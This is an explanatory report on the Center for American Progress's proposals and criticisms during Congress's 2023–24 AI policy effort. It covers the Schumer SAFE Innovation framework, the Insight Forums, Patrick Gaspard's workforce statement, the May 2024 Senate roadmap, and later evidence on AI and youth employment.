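# The Center for American Progress on Congress's AI agenda, from the Schumer forums to the House task force

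## What CAP wanted and what Schumer proposed in 2023

In 2023 and 2024, the United States Congress tried to work out what laws to pass on artificial intelligence. Chuck Schumer, the New York Democrat who then led the Senate majority, began the effort in June 2023 by setting out his aims in the SAFE Innovation framework. He then held nine closed-door meetings, called the Insight Forums, with outside participants, and in May 2024 he released a policy roadmap for the Senate's committees. A bipartisan House task force published its own report that December. The Center for American Progress (CAP), a left-leaning think tank in Washington, took part in this effort and criticized its results.

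Much of CAP's argument depends on the difference between enforceable rules, which are legal duties or bans that a regulator or court can apply, and voluntary commitments, which a company can usually abandon with little legal consequence. In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. PBS reported that they agreed to security testing done partly by independent experts and to digital watermarks for AI-generated images. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, objected that the White House had not described any way to hold the companies to these commitments.

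### CAP and its people

John Podesta, Bill Clinton's former chief of staff, founded CAP in 2003, according to Ballotpedia's *Center for American Progress*. CAP calls itself nonpartisan. Shahi and Conner (2023), writing to the White House on its behalf, described it as an institute devoted to "bold, progressive ideas". Davidson (2025), however, ranked it among the leading Democratic think tanks in Washington in *Neera Tanden to return to Center for American Progress*.

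Patrick Gaspard was CAP's president and chief executive during the events of 2023 and 2024, and in November 2023 he delivered *Patrick Gaspard's Statement for the Senate AI Insight Forum on Workforce* (2023). Neera Tanden leads CAP now. She had run it before serving as President Joe Biden's domestic policy adviser, and *Neera Tanden Rejoins CAP as President and CEO* announced her return in early 2025. In November 2026 she was also chief executive of CAP's sister organization, which listed her under that title for *Neera Tanden at the National Press Club* (2026).

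Adam Conner is the first head of CAP's technology policy team. According to his CAP staff biography, *Adam Conner*, he founded Facebook's Washington office in 2007, spent seven years at the company and was later the first Washington employee of Slack, the workplace messaging firm. Conner and Megan Shahi, the team's director of technology policy in 2023, wrote most of the relevant CAP papers.

The best-known person working on AI at CAP was Alondra Nelson, a distinguished senior fellow. As acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, she had led work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House published in October 2022. Its five principles are that automated systems should be safe and effective, not discriminate, protect people's data, come with notice and an explanation, and let people opt out and reach a human being. The Blueprint also describes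 how to put each principle into practice, but it creates no legal duties. *The Needed Executive Actions to Address the Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (Conner 2023) quotes its disclaimer that it did "not constitute binding guidance for the public or Federal agencies".

### The April request to the White House

CAP first proposed addressing this problem through the president. On 11 April 2023, Nelson argued in *AI Is Having a Moment* that old laws sometimes allow the quickest response to a new technology. Her examples included the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which had made clear that the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 covers automated hiring tools. Lawyers call this existing authority, meaning power that an agency already holds and can apply to AI without a new act of Congress.

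Conner's report followed later that month. He asked Biden to immediately issue an executive order based on the Blueprint. The order would require every federal agency to apply the Blueprint to its own use of AI, with a plan due in 90 days and implementation by 2024. Agencies and federal contractors would also have to assess their AI tools under the National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework, a guide to finding and reducing the risks of AI systems. Summaries would be public. To cover contractors, Conner proposed relying on a 1949 law that gives the president authority over federal procurement.

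A new White House Council on AI would coordinate the work and develop legislation to send to Congress. Each agency would publish a list of its existing authorities over AI and a plan for using them aggressively. Agencies writing any new regulation would have to analyze how it applied to AI tools. For instance, if the health department drafted new civil rights protections for Medicare patients, it would have to work out whether they covered the software that doctors and hospitals use. Conner also wanted a national plan for job losses, a review of AI developers' dependence on a few cloud computing companies, and advice on what a president could lawfully do about a dangerous AI system built in the United States.

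He started with the White House because he thought it was "poised to move fastest". He wrote that Congress had passed no significant technology regulation in 25 years and would probably pass only one AI law, if any. This was a reason for Biden not to wait for Congress, and for Congress to write broad principles that would outlast the products of 2023.

Such an order would have reached private companies only as government contractors or through laws that already covered them, and a later president could revoke it. Axios' *Progressives press Biden to issue an AI executive order* noted that lasting rules would need Congress. Conner told the outlet that CAP would urge lawmakers to pursue legislation as well as push the administration.

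CAP also accepted voluntary steps as a stopgap. In *White House Must Take More Action To Address AI Concerns* (2023), published on 4 May as Vice President Kamala Harris prepared to meet the heads of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, Conner asked the companies to adopt the Blueprint themselves, though he conceded that this would not guarantee responsible development. Five weeks later, Conner, Shahi and colleagues (2023) used stronger language, telling the Commerce Department that, without proper accountability mechanisms, the risks were too severe and AI "should simply not exist in an unchecked environment".

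### What the August paper asked Congress to enact

CAP published its fullest description of a law on 10 August, in *Priorities for a National AI Strategy* (Shahi and Conner 2023). The paper revised a letter that Shahi and Conner had sent to the White House in July. Among recommendations on subjects from elections to clean energy, they set out what they called "principles-based AI legislation".

Under the proposed statute, Congress would ban specific practices outright and also write broader principles into law, which a regulator would interpret and turn into detailed rules as the technology changed. Shahi and Conner picked two of the Blueprint's five principles to put into the statute. "Safe and effective systems" could become a duty of care, which generally means a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. A company that neglected to test a risky product could then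 be in breach even if no rule mentioned that product. The other principle would become an express ban on algorithmic discrimination, on top of existing civil rights law. They backed a separate federal statute for data privacy.

Congress would designate a federal agency to enforce all this, either a new one or an existing one with wider powers. Shahi and Conner warned that a vague grant of power over AI would invite a challenge in court, because under the major questions doctrine the Supreme Court expects Congress to speak clearly before an agency decides matters of great economic or political weight.

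The law's other requirements would vary with risk. It would designate high-risk uses, which Shahi and Conner wanted to include areas that affect people's livelihoods as well as public safety. They pointed to the European Union's AI Act, then a proposal, which treated employment and credit scoring as high-risk. The law would also ban some uses and update liability rules to determine who is responsible for harm. Designers, developers and deployers of AI would face accountability measures, possibly including audits and certifications. For the most dangerous systems, Congress might require technical kill switches or let the president temporarily remove a product from interstate commerce.

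Shahi and Conner's outline leaves out some of the hardest parts to draft. It does not list the practices to outlaw, choose the agency or propose a fine. It is also not quite consistent on pre-approval. It first recommends that the law "require pre-approval" for the highest-risk applications, then explains that such cases "should be able to go through" a government review, which could be read as making the review optional.

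### Schumer's framework and the new process

Schumer had already announced his own plan on 13 April. It had four "guardrails", which he labeled Who, Where, How and Protect. According to the law firm Pillsbury, they would require companies to review and test AI programs before release and give users the results. Conner reported the plan neutrally in April, but in his May column he called it an opportunity to put the Blueprint's principles into law.

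The June version was broader and less specific. Schumer presented it on 21 June at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, after months of talks with, by his count, more than 100 developers, executives, researchers and advocates. Senate Democrats published a one-page summary with five aims. "Security" covers national security and the economic security of workers who may lose their jobs. "Accountability" covers misinformation, bias, copyright and liability. "Foundations" means that AI should align with democratic values and that elections need protection. Under "explain", Congress would decide what the government and the public need to know about an AI system. "Innovation" means support for American-led AI technology.

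In *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, Schumer put innovation first, calling it "our north star". He defended safety largely as a condition for innovation, arguing that if people did not believe AI was safe, they would slow it down or stop it. He left open whether federal intervention to encourage innovation was necessary at all. But he did not trust companies to police themselves, saying they might not add guardrails voluntarily, "certainly not if their competitors won't be forced to do so".

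His other proposal was to depart from the Senate's usual procedure. Normally, a senator introduces a bill, and the Senate refers it to the committee that handles the subject. The committee's chair decides whether to take it up. If so, the committee may hold hearings, where witnesses make opening statements and each senator has about five minutes to question them. Members then amend the text and vote on whether to send it to the full Senate. Most bills don't get that far. The majority leader's main power comes afterwards, in deciding which bills reach the floor.

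Schumer's proposal, by contrast, covered the stage before there was a bill. He said that hearings were essential but would be too slow on their own, and that AI would have changed by the time Congress acted. He proposed forums where developers, executives, scientists, advocates and workers, including skeptics, would debate subjects from copyright to "doomsday scenarios" at one table. He would work with three other senators, the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. In the question session that CSIS (2023) transcribed, he said that the first forum would bring in industry leaders in September and that legislation would take months rather than years.

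The committees kept their formal power under Schumer's plan. He called them the "key drivers" of the response, and Axios (2023) reported that their chairs would still need to propose the legislation. The forums could influence senators' views but could not amend a bill or vote one out of committee.

### The two programs compared

| | Shahi and Conner, August 2023 | Schumer, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
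| Main duties | Duty of care; ban on algorithmic discrimination; accountability measures such as audits | A system that lets users understand why an AI gave an answer and where it came from |
| Who would bear them | Designers, developers and deployers of AI | "Companies", with no further definition |
| Checks before release | Government review of the highest-risk uses | None specified |
| Forbidden uses | Specific practices and unacceptable risks, not listed | "Certain practices", not listed |
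| Enforcer | A designated federal agency | None named |
| Consequence of a breach | Liability under new or updated law; temporary removal of dangerous AI from the market; no fines specified | None specified; liability is a topic for Congress to address |

The comparison slightly favors CAP because Schumer was setting an agenda for later legislation, as he said. But he had been more specific in April, and neither the June speech nor the one-page summary includes the duty to test before release. The word "require" appears once in the five aims, for aligning AI systems with democratic values, and a court could do little to enforce that as written. Schumer's firmest commitment was on explainability, where he said Congress needed "to require companies" to build a system that ordinary users could understand.

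Both programs covered biased algorithms, job losses, elections and market concentration, and both acknowledged the possibility of catastrophic risks. They differed more on transparency. Nelson had called in April for openness about training data and model parameters, the internal numbers that determine how a model behaves. Schumer thought that forcing companies to reveal their intellectual property would stifle innovation and help adversaries, so the explanations he proposed would not disclose the algorithms themselves.

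CAP has no known response to the SAFE Innovation framework itself. Conner's welcome in May was for the earlier plan. In August he and Shahi mentioned the framework once, noting that Schumer had made workforce security part of it, but they did not assess it before turning to their own proposals for workers. BSA (2023), the software industry's trade group, issued a statement the day the framework was released, urging legislation on AI risks. The free-market R Street Institute's *The Schumer AI Framework and the Future of Emerging Tech Policymaking* warned that a lot of regulation could be coming, while *To Legislate on AI, Schumer Should Start with the Basics* (2023), in Tech Policy Press, called for him to begin with something more elementary. The nearest thing from CAP's side is a line in Nelson (2023), *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum on Innovation*, that "regulation often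 spurs true innovation". She directed it at "some in industry" and did not mention Schumer's framework.

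## The Insight Forums and Gaspard's statement on jobs

Schumer's first Insight Forum took place on 13 September 2023, with 22 participants and more than 65 senators. He closed it to the press and the public, and senators could submit questions only in writing. Eight more forums, held by 6 December, covered innovation, the workforce, "high impact" uses (such as finance and health care), elections, privacy and liability, copyright and transparency, long-term risks, and national security.

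*US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) is a running record of the forums, kept for Tech Policy Press. The second forum lasted three hours, half the time allotted for the first, and the fourth had two hours for 16 people. The discussion was looser than at a committee hearing. At the eighth, Schumer asked each of the 17 participants to estimate, in 30 seconds or less, the probability that human-level AI would lead to doom. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Miller that the people who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in the matter. Schumer's office published written statements from participants, but outsiders know about the conversations mainly from what people said afterwards.

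### Closed doors and industry seats

Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat who attended the first forum, called closed-door sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent" for writing legislation, and asked why even the press had to stay outside. The Daily Beast's *Congress Is Blowing It When It Comes to AI Regulation* quoted a Republican critic, Josh Hawley of Missouri, who thought it ridiculous that "monopolists" were telling senators how to regulate them.

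Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University professor and co-author of the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, objected to industry's dominance of the first forum's guest list, calling it "a clear signal of whose voices Congress is taking more seriously". The Daily Beast counted 13 technology chief executives among the 22 participants, consistent with Miller's estimate that about 60 percent came from high-profile technology companies. Venkatasubramanian took part in the second forum six weeks later. He told Miller that many people there, "even from the business side", talked about needing rules of the road.

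In *Majority Leader Schumer Opening Remarks For The Senate's Inaugural AI Insight Forum*, Schumer described the first set of participants as "a very balanced group". He told the workforce forum, in *Senator Schumer Opening Remarks* (2023), that assembling balanced views had been "a top priority".

The figures partly support him. Miller counted 108 participants over the first six forums, of whom 44 came from industry, nearly 40 from civil society and 14 from academia, so industry was the largest group but well short of a majority. Miller's "civil society" category included labor unions and think tanks as far apart as CAP and the conservative Heritage Foundation. Julia Stoyanovich, a New York University professor who attended the fourth forum, said she was unhappy with the balance of the first but glad that later ones were more diverse. But Miller found only two civil society groups and one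 union among the 21 participants in the last forum, on national security, and judged it perhaps the least balanced of the nine.

About two-thirds of the Senate came to the first forum. When the workforce forum met on 1 November, senators were voting on a spending package and mostly staff attended, according to the Washington Examiner's *Schumer insight forums address workforce and high-risk industries*. So even if Schumer was roughly right about the series, technology companies had most of the seats at the forum that most senators saw.

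These critics were not speaking for CAP, which took part in the forums itself. Nelson attended the second forum, though Miller listed her under the Institute for Advanced Study, where she is a professor. She doubted Schumer's division of innovation into "transformational" and "sustainable" kinds, telling Miller that all of it needed to be transformational because "the status quo is not sustainable". Gaspard represented CAP at the third forum. In his written statement, he did not complain about the closed doors or the guest list.

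### Gaspard's case for spreading work

The workforce forum had 15 participants. Gaspard sat with officials of five unions, including the Communications Workers of America and National Nurses United, and with four people from Microsoft, Accenture, Indeed and Mastercard. The rest were three academics and representatives of two other think tanks, the conservative-leaning American Enterprise Institute and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), which favors faster adoption of AI. Schumer allotted an hour to risks for workers and an hour to opportunities. That left eight minutes per participant even if no senator spoke, so the written statements are a better guide to what each participant wanted.

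Gaspard began his statement, which the Center for American Progress published, with a remark by OpenAI's Sam Altman that jobs were "definitely going to go away". He said this might be "marketing hype" but thought Congress should prepare in case it was true. He cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI automation could affect 300 million full-time jobs worldwide, and warned that women and Black and Latino workers were overrepresented in the jobs most susceptible to it. He thought earlier federal help for people who lost work to trade or technology had covered too few of them and paid too little.

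Gaspard saw a better model in the response to the Great Depression, when unemployment peaked at about a quarter of American workers. He called that "close in scope" to a McKinsey projection that generative AI and other automation could take over 30 percent of hours worked by 2030. In 1938 Congress passed the Fair Labor Standards Act, which set a national minimum wage and the 40-hour week. Employers had to pay extra for overtime, so it was often cheaper to hire another person than to work existing staff longer. Mary Norton, the congresswoman who championed the bill, argued that it would reduce unemployment by spreading work over more people.

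Gaspard proposed five tools, starting with shorter hours. He wanted more workers to qualify for overtime. The salary threshold had guaranteed it to 63 percent of full-time salaried workers in 1975, he noted, but to fewer than 15 percent by 2023. He also suggested national paid leave, a lower threshold for counting as full-time, and perhaps a four-day week at five days' pay, citing trials in which a shorter week did not reduce productivity. But if people produce as much in four days as in five, their employer doesn't need to hire anyone else. The four-day week would protect jobs mainly where AI had already reduced the hours a company needed, and the company would have to give its staff the time off instead of keeping the savings.

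The second tool was "new rules or incentives" against layoffs. The measures he then described were all incentives: wage subsidies for existing staff who need significant retraining, and worksharing. In a worksharing program, a company cuts everyone's hours instead of laying off some workers, and the state pays them part of an unemployment benefit for the lost time.

Suppose a company has 100 workers, each earning $1,000 for a 40-hour week, and needs 20 percent less labor. Suppose also that unemployment insurance replaces half of lost wages. Each week would then look like this:

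| | 20 layoffs | 20 percent fewer hours for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| People still employed | 80 | 100 |
| Company's wage bill | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| State's benefit bill | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Income per person | $1,000 for 80 people, $500 for the other 20 | $900 for all ($800 in wages, $100 in benefits) |

The company and the state spend the same either way. With layoffs, 20 people lose half their income, while under worksharing everyone loses a tenth and nobody has to look for a job. In practice the costs would differ somewhat. A company that keeps 100 people may have to keep paying for 100 health plans. Laid-off workers also stop drawing benefits when they find new jobs, whereas worksharing benefits continue as long as the short week does. This makes worksharing best suited to a temporary slump, such as the pandemic, when the federal government covered the benefits. Even then, only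 about half the states had active programs. If software has permanently taken over a fifth of the work, the state could be subsidizing short weeks for years.

The third proposal was a targeted job guarantee, with the government acting as employer of last resort in the hardest-hit regions. CAP had supported the idea in 2018. Gaspard did not estimate the guarantee's cost or propose a wage.

He gave more detail on his fourth tool, unemployment insurance reform. Benefits would rise, last long enough for retraining and cover independent contractors. They could also increase automatically when a region or occupation suffered a shock. People in vulnerable occupations could draw an allowance while they retrained, before they lost their jobs.

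Gaspard mostly asked questions about taxes, the fifth tool, and did not propose a particular tax. He wanted corporations that profit from AI to pay their "fair share" if it displaced workers on a large scale, and said the tax system already favored capital over labor. He cited research co-written by Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who was at the same forum.

### Basic income, bargaining power and bans

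Gaspard preferred these measures to a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. He accepted cash support as part of the safety net, but worried that politicians could use a basic income as a pretext for abolishing programs that millions of families depend on, and that a payment too small to live on would be a "policy red herring". He also argued that cash could not replace the prospect of rising pay or the dignity many people find in good work.

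Gaspard wanted workers to have more say over how employers use AI, which Hollywood's writers and actors were already bargaining over. He backed the Protecting the Right to Organize Act, a bill to strengthen union rights, and proposed extending existing union contracts to similar workers in new parts of an industry. He gave particular attention to the low-paid contractors who sort through disturbing material to make AI systems safer, and wrote that they should have collective bargaining, including across a whole sector. He also asked for paid training and apprenticeships connected to actual jobs.

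Gaspard's last set of proposals came closest to the enforceable rules that CAP had sought in August. He asked for stronger regulation of AI in hiring and promotion, and for bans on "pervasive automated workplace surveillance and algorithmic management technologies". Algorithmic management generally means software that assigns shifts, sets targets or rates performance. Gaspard did not define the term or explain when surveillance becomes pervasive, and a literal ban could cover ordinary scheduling software. He also repeated CAP's request that Congress write the Blueprint's principles into law.

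Some of the unions had similar demands. Claude Cummings Jr., president of the Communications Workers of America, called for a ban on abusive surveillance and a right to appeal an AI system's decisions to a human. National Nurses United wanted employers to be required to show that their technologies were safe and equitable.

In *Senator Schumer Closing Remarks*, Schumer (2023) drew three lessons from the session: government needed guardrails to prevent job displacement and protect workers' rights, Congress should fund science and technology training, and the country should welcome more skilled immigrants. The first was close to what Gaspard and the unions wanted, though Schumer did not specify a rule or mention any of Gaspard's five tools.

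### The argument with Atkinson and Korinek

Gaspard's comparison with the Depression is loose, because the 1930s figure counts people without jobs, while McKinsey's counts hours of work that machines could take over. If software did 12 hours of every worker's 40-hour week, nobody would necessarily lose their job. A company might dismiss staff, shorten the week or use the spare time to produce more, depending partly on how much more it could sell. Gaspard acknowledged that the causes of the two disruptions were "quite different" and said he was taking inspiration from the 1930s. Better unemployment insurance might be worth having anyway, but much of the urgency in his statement depends on how many jobs might be lost.

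Robert Atkinson, ITIF's president, rejected the comparison. In ITIF's *Top 10 Things I Disagreed With* (2023), published the day after the forum, he listed talk of "Great Depression-like unemployment rates" among the claims he had heard there, without naming Gaspard. He wrote that bad fiscal and monetary policy, not technology, had caused the long unemployment of the 1930s.

Atkinson (2023), in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, argued that people who expect mass unemployment commit the lump of labor fallacy, the assumption that there is a fixed amount of work to be done. If an insurer automates claims processing and cuts a tenth of its staff, its customers pay slightly lower premiums and spend the savings on other things, which creates jobs elsewhere. He pointed out that American employment had grown as fast as the labor force from 1850 to 2023. He expected companies to adopt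 AI gradually and wanted Congress to speed up adoption.

Economists often make the same objection to plans for creating jobs by shortening the working week, so it weakens Gaspard's first tool as well as his forecast. But Atkinson agreed with him about unemployment insurance. He called it "often too parsimonious", proposed raising a federal payroll tax on employers to fund improvements, and wanted people to be able to train without losing their benefits. They disagreed again on taxes. Atkinson argued that companies can deduct wages at once but must spread deductions for machinery over several years. He did not mention that employers also pay payroll taxes on wages.

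Two of the economists at the workforce forum differed more in their views. Strain (2023), of the American Enterprise Institute, thought fears of technological unemployment were overblown, though he expected generative AI to profoundly change what workers do. Acemoglu (2023), in *Written comments for US Senate AI Insight Workforce Forum*, argued that AI was heading toward automation and surveillance, and that government could redirect it toward tools that make workers more productive.

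Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, questioned whether history was a good guide in *Preparing the Workforce for an Uncertain AI Future* (Korinek, 2023). He accepted that the economy had always produced new jobs to replace old ones. But he argued that every new job combines abilities people already have, so once machines have all those abilities, they can do the new jobs too. Wages could then fall toward the cost of running the machines.

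Korinek didn't claim to know whether this would happen, and recommended planning for three scenarios. In the first, AI resembles the steam engine or electricity. In the second, it matches human abilities across all work within 20 years, and in the third, it matches them across all cognitive work within five. He gave each scenario a probability of at least 10 percent. He wanted a commission to test the safety net and tax system against all three. He also wanted a plan from the Treasury and health departments within 12 months.

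Korinek proposed a "seed UBI" (universal basic income), a token payment that would put the administrative system in place and grow automatically if AI displaced labor on a large scale. Like Gaspard, he thought a large basic income would be a mistake under current conditions, because existing programs are cheaper and better targeted. They disagreed about what to do if human labor lost most of its market value. In that case Gaspard wanted the government to provide jobs, because he saw work as a source of dignity. Korinek saw work as "a means to an end" and thought people with a decent income could find meaning elsewhere. An advantage of Korinek's approach is that Congress would not have to decide in advance which forecast is right.

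### What had happened to jobs by 2026

By mid-2026, unemployment was still far below Depression levels. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen studied payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026). Total employment in their sample rose by about 6 percent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. It rose by about 4 percent in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI, meaning those with the most tasks that language models could do or speed up.

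Young workers had done much worse. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three, a decline of about 19 percent in the exposed group relative to the other. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no comparable gap among experienced workers. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks, and they came mostly from reduced hiring.

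It is uncertain how much of this AI caused. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen call the patterns descriptive in their summary of the paper, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026). The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use, and national surveys show a smaller gap than their payroll sample. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology companies.

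French evidence is similar. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the Banque de France, that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* put the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year. But contract terminations also fell, and companies that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from others in total employment.

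Research from Canada gives less reason to blame AI. In the Statistics Canada study *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, Mehdi and Frenette (2026) found that employment had generally grown through December 2025, regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. Growth was weaker for younger workers, but also for people without degrees, according to Academica's *StatCan analysis examines impact of generative AI on workforce*. The weaker growth among people without degrees is hard to attribute to AI, which mostly affects office and professional work. In November, MoneySense reported the conclusion of another Statistics Canada study in an article titled *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*.

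So far, Atkinson has been closer than Gaspard on total employment. He was less accurate on the speed of adoption. He expected it to be incremental, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research that puts AI use among American workers at close to 50 percent. McKinsey's date of 2030 is still ahead, and Korinek's five-year scenario runs until late 2028.

Gaspard designed much of his program for people who already had jobs and might lose them, but in both the American and French studies, the change appears mainly in hiring. Worksharing cannot help someone who has never been hired, and unemployment insurance usually requires a record of earnings. His proposals for apprenticeships and a job guarantee would be more useful to a 22-year-old looking for a first job.

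## The Senate roadmap of May 2024 and CAP's reply

On 15 May 2024, five months after the last Insight Forum, Senators Schumer, Rounds, Heinrich and Young published their roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group. Sixteen of its 31 pages contain recommendations, and most of the others list the forum participants and summarize the discussions. The senators presented the recommendations as areas of consensus for the Senate's committees to take up. They did not include a bill, and the committees did not have to follow the recommendations.

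Schumer had told an AI conference earlier that month that the Senate would not wait for "one huge comprehensive plan" (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024, *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap*). Committees would turn parts of the roadmap into bills as they became ready. In *Bipartisan Senate AI Roadmap Released*, the lawyers Fechner, Shapanka and Klein (2024) contrasted this with Europe's approach and noted that the senators did not "even contemplate" a comprehensive AI law.

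### How far the wording goes

The senators were most specific about money. They wanted federal spending on non-defense AI innovation to reach $32 billion a year, as the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory body, had recommended. They asked for emergency appropriations to reach that level sooner, and supported extra defense spending without giving a figure. They also called for passing the CREATE AI Act, which would authorize a shared pool of computing power and data for researchers.

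They were seldom as definite about rules:

| Subject | Wording | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | "at least $32 billion per year for (non-defense) AI innovation" | A specific sum, "as soon as possible" |
| Privacy | "supports a strong comprehensive federal data privacy law" | A law on five listed topics, including data security and data brokers |
| Discrimination | "explore how AI may affect some parts of our population differently" | Attention to the subject when a committee works on AI |
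| Workers | "legislation related to training, retraining, and upskilling" | A bill, possibly with incentives for employers and workers |
| Testing before release | "encourages companies to perform detailed testing and evaluation" | Voluntary action by companies |
| Social scoring | "Consider legislation to ban the use of AI for social scoring" | A discussion, which could end without a bill |

A committee that "considers" or "explores" something has done what the senators asked even if it then drops the subject. Where the senators used "supports," they at least took a position that voters can compare with their later votes. In a few places they asked committees to "develop" legislation, such as legislation to ensure that existing protections against child sexual abuse material cover AI-generated images.

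On discrimination, the senators wrote that AI should not violate existing antidiscrimination laws, but added that "some have concerns about the potential for disparate impact", which occurs when a practice that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage. The wording leaves open whether the senators shared the concern. They suggested that where existing law had gaps, committees might write requirements for high-risk uses case by case, "if necessary".

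The passage on testing is weaker than Schumer's plan of April 2023, which would have required companies to test AI programs before release. The senators instead encouraged companies not to release systems that "cannot meet industry standards", and asked committees to work out when a testing requirement would be justified. On jobs, they wanted committees to explore "ways to combat disruptive workforce displacement", but mentioned neither workplace surveillance nor any of the five tools Gaspard had proposed at the workforce forum.

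### Gaspard's statement, claim by claim

Gaspard replied the same day in CAP's *Congress Must Go Beyond the AI Roadmap To Truly Protect Americans*. He began by praising the roadmap for showing that both parties agreed Congress must "set the rules of the road" and that a privacy law had bipartisan support. He was right about privacy, which was already CAP's first priority. Two days earlier, Conner, Nelson and their colleague Ben Olinsky had argued in CAP's *Congress Must Take More Steps on Technology Regulation* that Congress would have to pass privacy rules before any AI law or as part of one, because AI models depend on data. The wider agreement was weaker than Gaspard suggested. Only four senators signed the roadmap, and they used the phrase "rules of the road" just once, when expressing concern that foreign adversaries might write them.

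He then warned against repeating the mistake of "leaving social media unregulated". "Unregulated" is an exaggeration, since social media companies had to obey general consumer protection law and a children's privacy statute. But his colleagues' column supplied some evidence for the complaint. After dozens of hearings, Congress had passed only one significant technology regulation in six years, the forced sale or ban of TikTok. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group shared some of this concern and cited data on social media and mental health, but it asked only for more study and for action by agencies.

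Gaspard said regulations were necessary to make AI tools "safe, effective, and free from discrimination", goals that match the first two principles of the Blueprint. He thought the roadmap acknowledged some real harms but exposed "gaps in agreement" about remedies. His description is accurate, since the senators reported that forum participants had proposed several ways to decide which systems need oversight, including by the computing power used to build them and by their uses. The senators suggested looking at a system's capabilities and left the choice to committees.

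Gaspard said that the senators were right to single out social scoring, meaning systems that rate people by their behavior, as a use to prohibit, but that they had named "only one high-risk area" of this kind. This overstates the senators' position, since they only asked committees to consider a ban. Gaspard also left out the next item in the roadmap, in which the senators asked committees to review whether "other potential uses for AI should be either extremely limited or banned", without naming any.

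"Tools that are biased and discriminatory also must be banned, full stop," he continued. This demand went further beyond the roadmap than any other in the statement, and it would be hard to write into law. Almost any hiring tool will recommend some groups slightly more often than others. Under current employment law, an employer can sometimes defend unequal results by showing that a test is relevant to the job, but an absolute ban would not allow that defense. CAP's August 2023 proposal to ban algorithmic discrimination was more workable because it would prohibit conduct without requiring a regulator to certify tools as unbiased.

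Gaspard also said that any regulatory framework "must contemplate prohibiting or restricting" other high-risk uses. "Contemplate" is hardly a stronger verb than "review". But he did give examples:

- **Automated firing.** The senators did not mention it.
- **Life-and-death health care decisions.** The senators asked committees to consider "appropriate guardrails" to protect patients. Elsewhere they asked whether some high-impact tasks need best practices for keeping a human involved, which would fall short of a legal duty.
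- **The federal government's own use of AI.** The senators were firmer here, writing that the government "must ensure appropriate testing and evaluation" of AI systems it buys. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies for the president, had also issued binding guidance in March 2024, known as M-24-10. It required agencies to assess and test AI that affects people's rights or safety. A statute would have been harder for a later president to undo.

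Finally, Gaspard warned against leaving industry "to self-police". The roadmap's passage on testing supports his warning, since it relies on companies' goodwill and the industry's own standards. The senators did not propose permanent self-regulation, but companies would police themselves until a committee acted.

Gaspard did not criticize the forums' guest lists, their closed doors or the $32 billion. Nelson was more severe, telling Tech Policy Press that a "year-long, closed-door process" had produced something "stripped of our shared values", including corporate accountability. Fortune (2024) quoted her as calling the roadmap "too flimsy to protect our values". Although she was a CAP fellow, her comments were not a CAP statement.

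### Automated firing under each approach

Suppose a warehouse company's software counts the items each worker packs and fires anyone who averages fewer than 100 an hour for two weeks. No manager reviews the decision. A worker with a back injury averages 80 and receives a termination notice on her phone.

The roadmap's publication would not have changed her position. She could already complain that the company had failed to accommodate a disability. The senators wanted regulators to have access to the information they need to enforce such laws. If a committee had drafted a bill granting that access and Congress had passed it, investigators could have examined the software. But if she were slow for a reason the law doesn't protect, the company could probably still fire her, because most states let employers dismiss people for almost any reason.

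Gaspard's proposal could mean a prohibition, which would require a manager to make the decision, or a restriction, under which software might still make it if the company met certain conditions. The Blueprint suggests notice, an explanation and an appeal to a person. M-24-10 presumed that government AI used in hiring or termination affects people's rights, and it required an impact assessment, real-world testing and continued monitoring, which could also serve as conditions. Gaspard did not choose between a prohibition and a restriction or say who would enforce either one.

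A manager who approves 50 notices in a morning would satisfy the prohibition without exercising much judgment, and the quota of 100 would be legal either way. CAP later worked on this wider problem in a joint project with two other groups and the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the labor movement. The institute's *A worker-centered approach to policy in the era of AI* lists "seemingly arbitrary disciplinary action or discharge" among the results of workplace AI, but argues that employers have produced the same results without it for decades because many workers have little bargaining power and few protections.

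### Other groups' reactions

Gaspard's reply was milder than most from advocacy groups. Miller and Hendrix (2024), in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*, collected 20 responses and found those from civil society "almost uniformly negative". Spencer Overton, a law professor at George Washington University, noted that the word "bias" appeared only three times in the roadmap, two of them in the appendix. Janet Haven of the research institute Data & Society called the roadmap a "warmed-over white paper" of things for Congress to "consider" or "explore".

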